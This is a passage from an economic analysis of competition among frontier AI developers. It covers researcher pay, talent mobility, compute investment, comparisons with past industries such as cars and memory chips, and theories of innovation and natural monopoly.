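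The amounts offered to researchers are uncertain because the contracts are private. In June 2025, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus.

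Press reports about individual researchers gave higher figures. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, aged 24, accepted about $250 million over four years after rejecting an offer of half as much. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, turned down a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch joined Meta a few months later. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new research group.

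Pay also seems to be high for less famous employees. If OpenAI had an illustrative 8,000 employees, its $2.6 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026 would average $325,000 each for the quarter, on top of salary. A few very large awards could be raising the average, but awards to a handful of famous employees are unlikely to explain the whole sum. The accounting cost of shares also depends on the company's valuation. Compute remains the bigger expense, averaging $12.5 billion a quarter if OpenAI kept to its plan for 2026.

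### How freely researchers move

The *State of Talent Report* (2025), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that 80% of employees at Anthropic stayed for at least two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction, though some imbalance is natural because Anthropic was smaller and hiring quickly. The report came out before Meta made its largest offers.

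Some employees who leave AI companies start competing ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in 2025. A company that refuses to match an outside offer may therefore strengthen an existing rival or create a new one.

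California law makes it easier for researchers to leave for a competitor, because the state's courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. British law allows these agreements within limits, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some UK researchers from joining competitors for up to a year.

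Research on earlier industries suggests that rules on non-competes affect how often people change jobs. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in computing changed employers more often in California's computer clusters than in those of other states, but they found no such difference outside computing. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that after Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, its inventors became less likely to change employers than inventors in comparable states. Neither study covers AI researchers. But if the pattern holds for them, part of their high pay comes from the law, because an employer that can't stop people leaving has to pay them to stay.

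### Rivalry, demand or cheap money

Rising demand explains a large part of the spending on compute. Epoch AI (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record investment wasn't buying enough compute. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold. Anthropic's compute bill rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second, while its revenue more than doubled.

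Spending has also depended on investors' willingness to lend. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, much of it arranged before revenue surged. Without those loans, Anthropic would probably have had to build more slowly, no matter how worried it was about competition from OpenAI.

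Meta provides the clearest sign of rivalry. It began its hiring campaign after its Llama 4 models had disappointed users, and then shifted resources towards frontier AI. It was reacting to other companies' success, not to a surge in its own AI sales. Anthropic's prospectus also described competitive pressure, and Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to do the work of improving AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, but this risk concerns research, which current customer demand does not explain.

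Companies could buy too many chips to keep up with rivals without leaving any idle, because research can use almost any amount of compute.

The timing of new orders is better evidence of what drives investment. If demand drives it, a developer should order more after its own sales rise. If rivalry drives it, a developer should order more after a competitor's surprise release or large contract, even when its own sales are flat. If easy borrowing drives it, orders should fall when borrowing becomes harder, whatever rivals do. Spending is a poor substitute because it follows from contracts signed months or years earlier. For example, Anthropic's compute costs rose faster than its revenue in the third quarter, but that may only mean it had expected more customers.

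Contract dates are often secret, so outsiders can't yet run this test properly for compute. Hiring may be easier to study. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would show whether one company advertises more research jobs soon after the other releases a stronger model. The archive would not show what either company paid or who left.

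## Comparison with earlier industries

Hassabis's claim covers the whole history of technology, so testing it requires comparing AI with older industries. Economists and management researchers have measured how quickly rivals entered earlier markets, how long high profits lasted and how many companies survived. Their results give the claim some support on speed, but very little on the number of competitors.

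### How quickly rivals used to arrive

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long it took competitors to begin entering the market after the launch of each of 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort think the main reason is that knowledge and skills began to pass more easily between firms.

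Forty-six products in a century is only a few per decade, and all of them had turned out to be important. Poletti, Engelland and Ling used a much larger sample in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*. They read every new-product announcement in the Wall Street Journal from 1985 to 2004 and kept the 630 products that all three considered new to the world. For 423 of these, they found a competitor that later announced something similar. The average time until the first such announcement fell from 377 days for products from 1985 to 171 days for those from 2004. When a third company followed, it did so an average of 115 days after the second.

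By this standard, followers in AI are not unusually fast. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 at four to six months, and 171 days falls within that range. Makers of food, soap and office equipment already faced imitators about that quickly two decades earlier.

Leading AI developers catch up with each other faster than companies in earlier industries did. In spring 2026, Meta and Anthropic each released a model that was about two months behind the best, while the shortest wait in the sample of 423 products was 91 days. But most new AI models are improvements on existing ones, and Poletti and colleagues left out products that were merely "new and improved". Reasoning models are a closer match because they were a new kind of product. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, faster than the 2004 average but slower than the fastest earlier case.

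The figure of 171 days may also be too low, because it leaves out products that nobody imitated, and the study excluded drugs and cars, which take longer to develop. If the researchers stopped looking for imitators soon after 2004, they could only have recorded short waits for the latest products. The average wait was falling by about 11 days a year. At that rate it would have reached zero around 2022, so the fall must have slowed at some point.

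### What copying used to cost

Hassabis estimates that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. The economist Edwin Mansfield found a much smaller gap in older industries. For a study published in 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that copying cost about 65% as much as inventing on average, and took about 70% as long.

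Copying costs varied widely. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had practical experience that its patents did not disclose. Patents gave limited protection, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

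AI looks much cheaper to copy than products in earlier industries. Epoch AI guesses that training DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1. That estimate covers only training, so it is not directly comparable with Mansfield's figure, which includes applied research, prototypes, factories and the costs of starting production and marketing.

Knowledge also seems to spread faster in AI. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals usually learned within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop something, and generally knew in detail within about a year how a new product worked. In AI, an academic team built a rough equivalent of AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies had their own reasoning models within months of o1.

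### Whether leads have become harder to keep

In 1994 the management scholar Richard D'Aveni described a new kind of competition, hypercompetition, in which rivals move in so easily and quickly that no company can keep an advantage (Lindskov, 2021). Some researchers later argued that this had become normal across the economy. If they were right, one of today's fastest-moving industries could easily be the most competitive ever.

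Researchers have tested the idea by following companies' profits. *Same as It Ever Was* (McNamara, Vaaler and Devers, 2003) illustrates the reasoning with 100 businesses that must repeatedly choose a technology. Each choice leaves 80% of them with the same profits as before. If they choose every five years, 64 will have steady profits for a decade, compared with only about 11 if they choose every year. More intense competition should therefore make profits less stable and make unusually high profits fade sooner.

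McNamara and colleagues looked for these signs in about 114,000 annual results from the divisions of listed American companies between 1978 and 1997. Their estimates imply that a division earning 10 percentage points more than average on its assets one year would keep about 6.7 of those points the next, so half of the extra profit would be gone in under two years. The rate at which extra profits faded showed no lasting upward trend.

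Other measures rose and fell. The share of divisions that left their industry each year rose from 6% in 1978 to about 15% in the mid- to late 1980s, dropped in the early 1990s and returned to 15% in 1997. Lasting features of an industry, company or division explained 71% of the variation in profits in 1978–81, 64% in 1985–88 and about 68% during the 1990s. The authors suspect that deregulation and freer trade disrupted markets for a time in the 1980s. In data ending in 1988, this disruption would have looked permanent.

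Wiggins and Ruefli's *Schumpeter's ghost* followed two large samples of firms over time and found that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain. But Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2020) found that unusually high profits lasted as long as before, although firms had become slightly less likely to survive. On balance, the evidence for a general rise in competition is weak.

Copying a product is easier than winning its customers, so the first company in a market can keep its lead even when imitators arrive quickly. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) gives the example of money market funds, which are very easy to imitate. The first fund of a given type still had an average market share of 29.2%, compared with 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. The paper also cites a study in which the first company in a market was more profitable than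 its followers for 12 to 14 years. An AI developer could likewise keep its customers after others have matched its test scores.

The profit studies can't rule out that AI is exceptional, because an average across hundreds of industries can hide one extreme case. They are more useful as a warning about executives' impressions. McNamara and colleagues found writers in the 1930s, 1950s and 1970s who each believed change was unusually fast in their own day. They quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg: "We glorify ourselves by describing our own times as turbulent." The executives Hassabis cited may have made the same mistake.

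### The crowded early car industry

Early American car makers faced many more competitors than frontier AI developers do. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, used a list of every company that made cars for sale to the public from 1895 to 1966. In 1907, 82 companies entered the industry. The industry had 272 companies in 1909 but only nine in 1941. More than a tenth of the companies left each year for much of this time.

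Many of those 272 companies were tiny, so it would be unfair to compare them with only the few AI developers at the frontier. The LM Arena ratings give a broader count of AI developers, with models from 59 organisations. From 1905 to 1924, a list of the leading American makes of car had 14 or 15 names, though some makes shared an owner. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led Epoch AI's index between late 2025 and late 2026. AI therefore had fewer competitors than the early car industry, both overall and among the leaders.

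The car industry's early leaders often lost their position. Klepper's lecture slides list Locomobile as an early leader but not among the later top ten. By 1911, Ford and General Motors were the two largest producers, with 38% of output between them. Their combined share passed 60% in the 1920s, and with Chrysler they made over 80% of American cars after 1930.

In Klepper's model, an industry can become concentrated even if companies copy each other quickly. Every company can copy the best improvements for free after one period, but a large company gains more from its own improvements before then. For example, research that saves $10 a car is worth $1 million to a company that makes 100,000 cars, but only $10,000 to one that makes 1,000. The large company can therefore afford more research, which lowers its costs and helps it grow. Eventually newcomers can't compete, and the weaker companies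 close.

AI developers have a similar incentive, because a company with more customers can spread the cost of a new model more widely. If the same process is at work, short lags won't prevent the industry from shrinking to a few companies.

Many companies have entered AI so far, but few prominent ones have left, and some of those left only partly. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024, but Inflection stayed in business and turned to selling AI to companies. Carmakers also left their industry in different ways, including through mergers. General Motors began as a merger in 1908, and Walter Chrysler built his company from two leading firms that had combined after running into trouble.

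Employees in earlier industries also left to start rivals, as the founders of Anthropic did. Klepper argues that Detroit became the centre of the car industry largely in this way. Four successful early companies happened to be in the area, and their former employees founded many others nearby.

### Products that come in generations

AI models resemble hard disk drives and memory chips more than early cars in that each new generation quickly makes the last one outdated, so companies must win the lead again. This helped newcomers in some industries and the existing leader in others.

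Disk drives are the best-known example of the first pattern. Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, used them to develop his theory of disruptive technology. New, smaller drives held too little data for the leading companies' main customers, so those companies tended to neglect them. Other companies sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers, improved them and eventually took much of the old market too. However, Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that across high-technology industries with several product generations, early entry helped only companies with strong technical skills.

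The opposite happened in memory chips. Samsung was first to market in several successive generations. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that it made high profits early in each generation, when it had most of the market and faced little price competition, and invested them in the next. Anthropic is trying something similar by spending the income from its current models on developing new ones. If that works, fast technical progress could protect a leader.

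The technical lead in AI has so far changed too often to resemble Samsung's, though often by very small margins. The sales lead changed only once in the first three quarters of 2026, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Researchers usually judge leadership in older industries by sales, so the sales lead is the better comparison.

Spreadsheet software shows how different those two kinds of lead can be. VisiCalc, the first easy-to-use spreadsheet program, came out in May 1979, and SuperCalc followed nine months later. According to Poletti and colleagues, SuperCalc was a better product but failed to break VisiCalc's hold on the market, because computer makers were already selling VisiCalc with their machines. Lotus 1-2-3, launched in January 1983, overtook VisiCalc by adding charts and a database and advertising directly to customers. Microsoft's Excel, launched in 1987, overtook Lotus by the end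 of the decade.

VisiCalc stayed ahead for about three years after its first imitator arrived. AI companies that sell through cloud providers or build models into office software may gain a similar advantage.

### Investment booms and rivalry

Heavy spending does not make an industry unusually competitive. British investors spent heavily on railways in the 1840s, but a line between two towns does not compete with a line between two others. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid much more optical fibre than customers then needed. Many ran networks between the same cities, and the excess capacity made prices collapse.

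Investment soared in both the railway and telecoms booms, although many railways had a route to themselves and telecoms companies often competed on the same routes. The cloud companies' spending on data centres is therefore weak evidence of how competitive AI is.

### How AI compares on the five measures

The table collects the evidence on individual industries. A dash means the studies above give no comparable figure, though other sources may.

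| Industry | Catch-up lag | Changes of leader | Prices and margins | Bidding for inputs | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cars, 1895–1941 | – | Early leaders lost ground; Ford and General Motors were the top two by 1911 | – | – | 272 firms in 1909, nine in 1941 |
| Hard disk drives | – | Newcomers often took over when drives became smaller | – | – | – |
| Memory chips | – | Samsung led several generations in a row | High profits early in each generation | – | – |
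| Spreadsheets, 1979 to late 1980s | Nine months to the first rival | VisiCalc, then Lotus 1-2-3, then Excel | – | – | Lotus bought VisiCalc's maker and withdrew the product |
| Frontier AI, 2025–26 | About two months between some leading developers; four to six for open-weight models | At least four in ten months by test score; one in 2026 between OpenAI and Anthropic by revenue | 85% gross margin at Anthropic; an 80% price cut on OpenAI's lightest model | Reported pay of $250 million over four years for one researcher | Three companies led in a year; few prominent exits |

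AI seems to stand out most from earlier industries in how quickly the leading developers match each other. AI companies did this about as fast as detergent makers, or faster, even though a rival to Claude takes far more money and research than a rival detergent. The technical lead also changes unusually often.

The sharp price cuts for light models are a sign of strong competition, but Anthropic's margin is not. Samsung also combined high early profits with fast technical progress, so AI isn't unusual in having both.

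Judged by the number of companies and how often they fail, AI looks less competitive than the early car industry. Hassabis's "life or death" description fits the car industry better, since the number of car makers fell by about 97% between 1909 and 1941.

The inputs column is almost empty, so this evidence is not enough to test the claims about talent. A proper test would compare offers to AI researchers with what earlier companies paid scarce specialists, adjusted for inflation and for how much those specialists could earn their employers.

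The table therefore supports the claim that rivals have seldom matched such expensive products so quickly, but not that AI is the most competitive industry ever. The broader claim would require weighing the number of failed companies against how quickly rivals caught up, and there is no obvious way to do that.

### Why a ranking would be unreliable

AI is hard to compare with earlier industries because it is so young. Modern chatbots became a mass product only when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) describe a common pattern in which a new market begins with few firms and high prices, many more firms enter before sales take off, and prices then fall. In the car industry, the list of leading makes never had more than six names until 1900, although 69 companies had entered by then. AI's small group of leaders looks ordinary compared with the car industry's at the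 same age. We can't yet tell whether many more companies will join them, but the rising cost of frontier models makes that less likely.

Researchers also measure lags in different ways. Agarwal and Gort measured the time until a competitor arrived, whether or not its product was as good. The AI studies measured how long a follower took to match a score. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, used citations to trace how knowledge spread and found typical lags between companies of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Mansfield's survey suggested that companies understood a rival's new product within about a year. These two findings are compatible because a company can understand an idea long before it cites it.

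Mansfield's figure of 70% is the imitator's development time as a share of the innovator's. The lag between their launches also depends on when the imitator started. For example, an innovator might need five years and an imitator three and a half. If the imitator starts on the day the innovator launches, it will be three and a half years behind. If it hears about the project 18 months after it begins and starts immediately, both companies will finish at the same time.

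Failed companies are easy to miss in historical records because some sources begin with the first successful company and leave out pioneers that failed before it. In a study of 36 product categories cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, 47% of the pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the companies that became early market leaders. The measured failure rate also depends on how researchers define a market. That study treated Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, but Lieberman and Montgomery see it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. By contrast, reporters and analysts record even minor AI developers that a historian in 2100 might never hear of, which makes AI look more crowded than an older industry with the same number of companies.

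A month's delay matters more in industries that improve faster. According to METR's data, the length of tasks that closed AI models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a model four months behind can handle tasks only about 60% as long as the leading model can. In an industry where performance doubles every two years, as it long did for computer chips, a company would need to be about 17 months behind to have the same disadvantage. Task length and chip performance are not equivalent, but the comparison shows why a short lag in AI can leave a large difference in quality.

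A short lead can also cover much of an AI model's time on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight and a half months after GPT-5, so a four-month lead would last nearly half that time. If a detergent sells for ten years, a lead of 171 days covers less than 5% of its life. Comparing AI with slower-changing products only by the months before a rival catches up therefore makes competition in AI look harsher than it is.

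## Economic theory of investing when rivals copy quickly

A developer has to pay for a model before it knows how soon rivals will match it. Economists studied this problem long before AI, and they disagree about whether competition encourages innovation. The answer depends largely on what a company earns before others copy its innovation, and on what it would have earned without innovating.

### How much of the value an innovator keeps

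Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps. The rest goes to customers and to rivals that copy. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why the innovator's share is often small in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). An invention is information, which is expensive to discover but cheap to pass on. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents help, but no law can define an idea precisely enough to stop every imitator. Ideas are also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge one without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay.

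Arrow concluded that private companies will invest too little in research, especially in basic research, which mainly helps other researchers. However, once an idea exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free. Copying reduces a developer's reward but also gives its customers cheaper models.

Developers can recover the cost of an innovation even if they keep only a small share of the value it creates. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, found that producers kept very little of the gains from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, about 2.2% according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. If a model cost $3 billion and created $200 billion of value, a 2.2% share would be $4.4 billion, more than the model cost. Nordhaus's estimate is an average for American business over half a century, so AI developers may keep much more or much less.

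### When a short lead pays

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop. It earns $1 billion a month above its running costs while it is ahead of its rivals, then $0.1 billion a month for a year after they catch up. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| Length of lead | Earned while ahead | Earned in the next year | Development cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
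| Three months | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Six weeks | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.3 |

Halving the lead from six months to three reduces profit by more than two-thirds. The company breaks even with a lead of 1.8 months.

It may make sense for a company to finish a project that will lose money overall if it can't recover what it has already committed. Suppose a company has irreversibly committed $1 billion to a model and expects a lead of only six weeks. Finishing the model costs another $2 billion and brings in $2.7 billion, so the company loses $0.3 billion overall. If it stops and earns nothing, it loses $1 billion. Once the $1 billion is committed, a lead of 24 days is enough to justify finishing. Developers that sign contracts for compute years ahead may therefore keep training new models even if rivals turn out to be faster than expected. But this reasoning can't explain why they signed the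 contracts.

Whether leading is worthwhile also depends on what the company would earn if it didn't lead. If it could copy someone else's model for $0.5 billion and then earn $0.1 billion a month for a year, it would make a profit of $0.7 billion, and leading would be better only with a lead of more than two and a half months. But if skipping a model would cost the company $0.5 billion in lost business from existing customers, even the six-week lead, with its loss of $0.3 billion, would be better.

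The lead in this example is the time during which customers pay extra, which may be longer than rivals need to match a benchmark score. The stable revenue shares of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that customers are slow to switch. If so, a two-month benchmark lead could be worth much more than two months of high revenue.

### Whether monopoly or competition encourages innovation

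Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace two opposing views of how competition affects innovation. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that competition can weaken the incentive to innovate by taking away the profits that reward success. If rivals copied every invention immediately, firms would have little reason to pay for research. Patents give inventors a temporary monopoly for the same reason.

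Arrow pointed out that a company's incentive to invent depends on how much the invention adds to its profits. Suppose a protected monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new process would raise this to $150 million. The monopolist gains only $50 million by inventing it. In a competitive industry, an outside inventor could license the process to every company and collect up to the full $150 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones.

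A monopolist might also invest more to keep a new competitor out, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in the 1980s. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million, but each company would earn $30 million if a newcomer invented something and entered the market. The newcomer would gain $30 million from the invention, but the monopolist would lose $70 million by letting it in, so the monopolist should be willing to pay more for the same invention.

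Arrow's argument doesn't fully fit AI because it leaves out the difficulty of preventing copying. Arrow's outside inventor can charge every user, but an AI developer often can't charge a company that learns from its model. Arrow accepted that monopoly might encourage more invention if it let the inventor keep more of the value. But his monopolist is a company that no newcomer can challenge. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much more like temporary leaders that others can overtake, a case he treated as closer to competition.

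### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined the two effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, two companies sell the same product and advance one step at a time. They are always either level or one step apart.

When companies are level with their rivals, competition keeps their profits low, so each has a lot to gain by moving ahead. This is called the escape-competition effect. In the earlier example, a level company earns $0.1 billion a month and would gain $0.9 billion a month by pulling ahead. If level companies avoided a price war and earned $0.5 billion a month each, pulling ahead would gain a company only $0.5 billion a month.

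But competition discourages innovation by a company that is behind, an effect named after Schumpeter. The company already earns little, and it would still earn little against an equal rival once it caught up. When competition is weak, companies are level most of the time, so more competition speeds up innovation overall. When competition is already strong, one company is usually behind, so more competition slows innovation down. A graph of innovation against competition is therefore shaped like an upside-down U.

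The model also includes free copying. Let *h* be the rate at which a follower catches up without doing any research, *π* the leader's profit, and *Δ* the strength of competition between level companies, which runs from ½ (full collusion) to 1 (no profit). If future profits count as much as present ones, the research rates are:

- for each level company, *n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2*Δπ*) − *h*
- for a follower, *n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2*π*) − *h* − *n*₀

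A rate of 1 means one step forward per period on average. The next table uses these formulas with illustrative values of *π* = 0.5 and *Δ* = 1, so level companies compete away all their profit. New advances are steps beyond anything either company has achieved.

| Rate of free copying | Research rate of each level company | Share of time spent level | New advances per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17% | 0.34 |
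| 0.5 | 0.62 | 35% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 94% | 0.23 |

In this model, faster copying always makes level companies do less research, because a lead is worth less. But it also brings companies level more often, which gives them a reason to try to move ahead. With these values, some copying speeds up progress, but a lot slows it down.

The model leaves out an important part of AI competition, the research that leading companies do while they are ahead. In the model, a company that is one step ahead does no research, because its rival would automatically copy its previous step if it moved further. The values in the table are also arbitrary, so we can't use them to judge whether AI has too much copying or too little.

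Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted U with data on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin, after subtracting the cost of capital. Innovation peaked when this measure was about 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of 5%. Because successful innovation can itself weaken competition, they also used changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British competition authority, and still found an inverted U.

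AI developers are hard to place on this curve because its measure of competition was designed for established industries and doesn't work well for a company that spends far ahead of its sales. On that measure, 1 means perfect competition. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026 would put it at about 0.85 before the cost of capital, to the left of the peak. OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue, so it would score more than 2.

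Later evidence is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen report that data from several countries, including France, Switzerland and South Africa, support the curve. But one study found that competition reduced innovation in the United States, and another that it increased innovation in Spain. Innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up AT&T, yet a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" and that competition helps innovation more often than it harms it.

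### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some scholars think AI will end up with too little competition. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out the case for natural monopoly and rejects it.

Narechania and Sitaraman give three main reasons why AI could be a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, so the average cost per answer falls as a company answers more questions. More users also provide more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Finally, only a few companies can currently build the best models. They therefore want governments to consider regulating prices and quality, funding competitors, creating a public alternative or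 changing how AI companies are governed.

Goldstein and Salib begin their reply by pointing out that several companies have held the lead, that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google despite its early advantages, and that prices have fallen. They compare OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025, with GPT-5, which cost $1.25 in August. That looks like an eightfold price drop in about eight months, for a better model.

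The comparison leaves out a price cut. OpenAI released the full o3 model in April 2025 and cut its input price by 80%, to $2, in June. GPT-5's input price was therefore only 37.5% below o3's reduced price, and its output price was higher, at $10 compared with $8. Prices did fall, and in less time than the essay suggests, but most of the fall came from a cut to an existing model. Prices for the best models also did not keep falling steadily, since Claude Fable 5's output price was $50 in 2026.

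Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare roughly $1 billion for training GPT-5, plus perhaps $5 billion for serving customers, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of over $13 billion. But a developer also has to pay for failed experiments and the next model. OpenAI's research and development cost about $19 billion that year, more than its revenue. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to heavy investment in research and growth, not to the failure of earlier models. That is fair, but a company that stopped investing would soon lose its place at the frontier.

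The size of the research cost also doesn't determine whether AI is a natural monopoly. If research costs *F* and each answer costs *c*, one company can supply *Q* answers for *F* + *cQ*, while two companies that each do their own research need 2*F* + *cQ*, which is more however small *F* is. Goldstein and Salib compare AI with a ping-pong ball factory that reaches full capacity, after which a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply. But an AI developer can add data centres without training its model again, so on cost alone AI looks like a natural monopoly. A large market can still support several companies, even if they duplicate each other's research.

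Power-law scaling is a stronger point in their favour. Model performance improves with training compute, but each gain takes far more compute than the last. If a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12% higher. Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. This helps explain how followers get close to the leader on a small budget.

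It doesn't show that customers will find the follower's model nearly as good. A slightly lower error rate can matter a lot in a long task, where one mistake may ruin the result. OpenAI and Anthropic's much higher revenue is consistent with a small technical advantage being worth a lot of money.

Training costs also fall quickly, halving every eight months according to an estimate used by Goldstein and Salib. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib draw a comparison with railways. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a second company could have built the same line a few years later for a fraction of the price.

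Their main example is less precise. They write that DeepSeek beat GPT-4 "just a year" after its release, at a tenth of the training cost. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before DeepSeek published V3, and V3's training cost was about a twentieth of GPT-4's by their own figures (just over $5 million and over $100 million). They accept that the smaller figure excludes research, but reply that anyone can now repeat the training for about $5 million. That supports their point about old capabilities, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier, where spending has risen quickly even as older models have become cheaper to reproduce.

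Goldstein and Salib's last main argument is that user data is almost irrelevant, because today's models improve largely through reinforcement learning, which depends on good practice problems and reliable ways to check the answers. They add that too much training on what users like can make a model flatter users. They accept that data from use could matter again if models have to learn from real jobs, such as an electrician's.

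That may happen sooner in office work. Narayanan and Kapur describe how a developer could train models on records of agents working inside customers' companies, the software those agents use, and the customers' private tests. Businesses have mostly refused this, but one willing customer in each sector might be enough to start the cycle. The premise about user data is therefore the one most likely to become outdated.

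Goldstein and Salib make a good case that one company is unlikely to control all useful AI. They are less convincing about how cheaply a newcomer could reach the frontier. They also think some market power may be useful, because temporary profits can pay for new models before followers compete those profits away. They would therefore do nothing about an AI monopoly for now, even if one appeared.

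In one of their possible futures, set in 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% as profit, because competition has pushed prices down to little more than the cost of running the models. Those prices would leave almost nothing to pay for developing new models.

### Why a few developers might stay profitable

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects neither a monopoly in AI nor prices that fall to cost. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared AI with cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four large suppliers. Entry takes a lot of money and skill, and a new entrant would reduce the profits it hoped to share. Amodei also thinks AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do.

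He called the likely result a Cournot equilibrium, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price then adjusts until customers buy it all. This fits AI quite well because developers order compute years ahead. In the Bertrand paradox, by contrast, companies choose prices and can always serve more customers.

In Cournot's theory, the price depends on how many companies compete. Suppose customers buy 12 − *P* billion units when the price is $*P*, and each unit costs $2 to supply. With *n* identical companies, the price is (12 + 2*n*) ÷ (*n* + 1).

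| Companies | Price | Profit per company before research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | $25.0 billion |
| 3 | $4.50 | $6.25 billion |
| 4 | $4.00 | $4.0 billion |
| 9 | $3.00 | $1.0 billion |

A numerical example illustrates Amodei's argument. If each company must spend $5 billion on research, three can make a profit. If a fourth entered, all four would lose money, so it should stay out.

Cheap copying weakens Amodei's account. If a follower needs to spend only $1 billion, a fourth company can enter and earn $3 billion after research costs, while the three leaders each lose $1 billion. Followers could keep entering until there were nine companies. The account therefore depends on customers continuing to see the leaders' models as different from the followers', or on followers being unable to get enough compute.

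Amodei also explained why a developer might be profitable in one year and not in the next. Suppose it buys $100 billion of compute and expects to use half to serve customers, who will pay $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers turn out to want only $90 billion of services, more of the compute goes to research and the company loses $10 billion. He doesn't expect developers to put all their money into research, because the returns diminish. Raising the research budget from $50 billion to $70 billion is only a 1.4-fold increase, and the money may be better spent elsewhere.

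Patel objected that a company can charge high prices only while its model is better than the alternatives, so profits require continual progress. Amodei disagreed, but conceded that AI might eventually learn to build AI models itself. In that case, the ability to build models could spread throughout the economy, and he did not know whether any company would still have a lasting advantage.

### Why investment has kept rising

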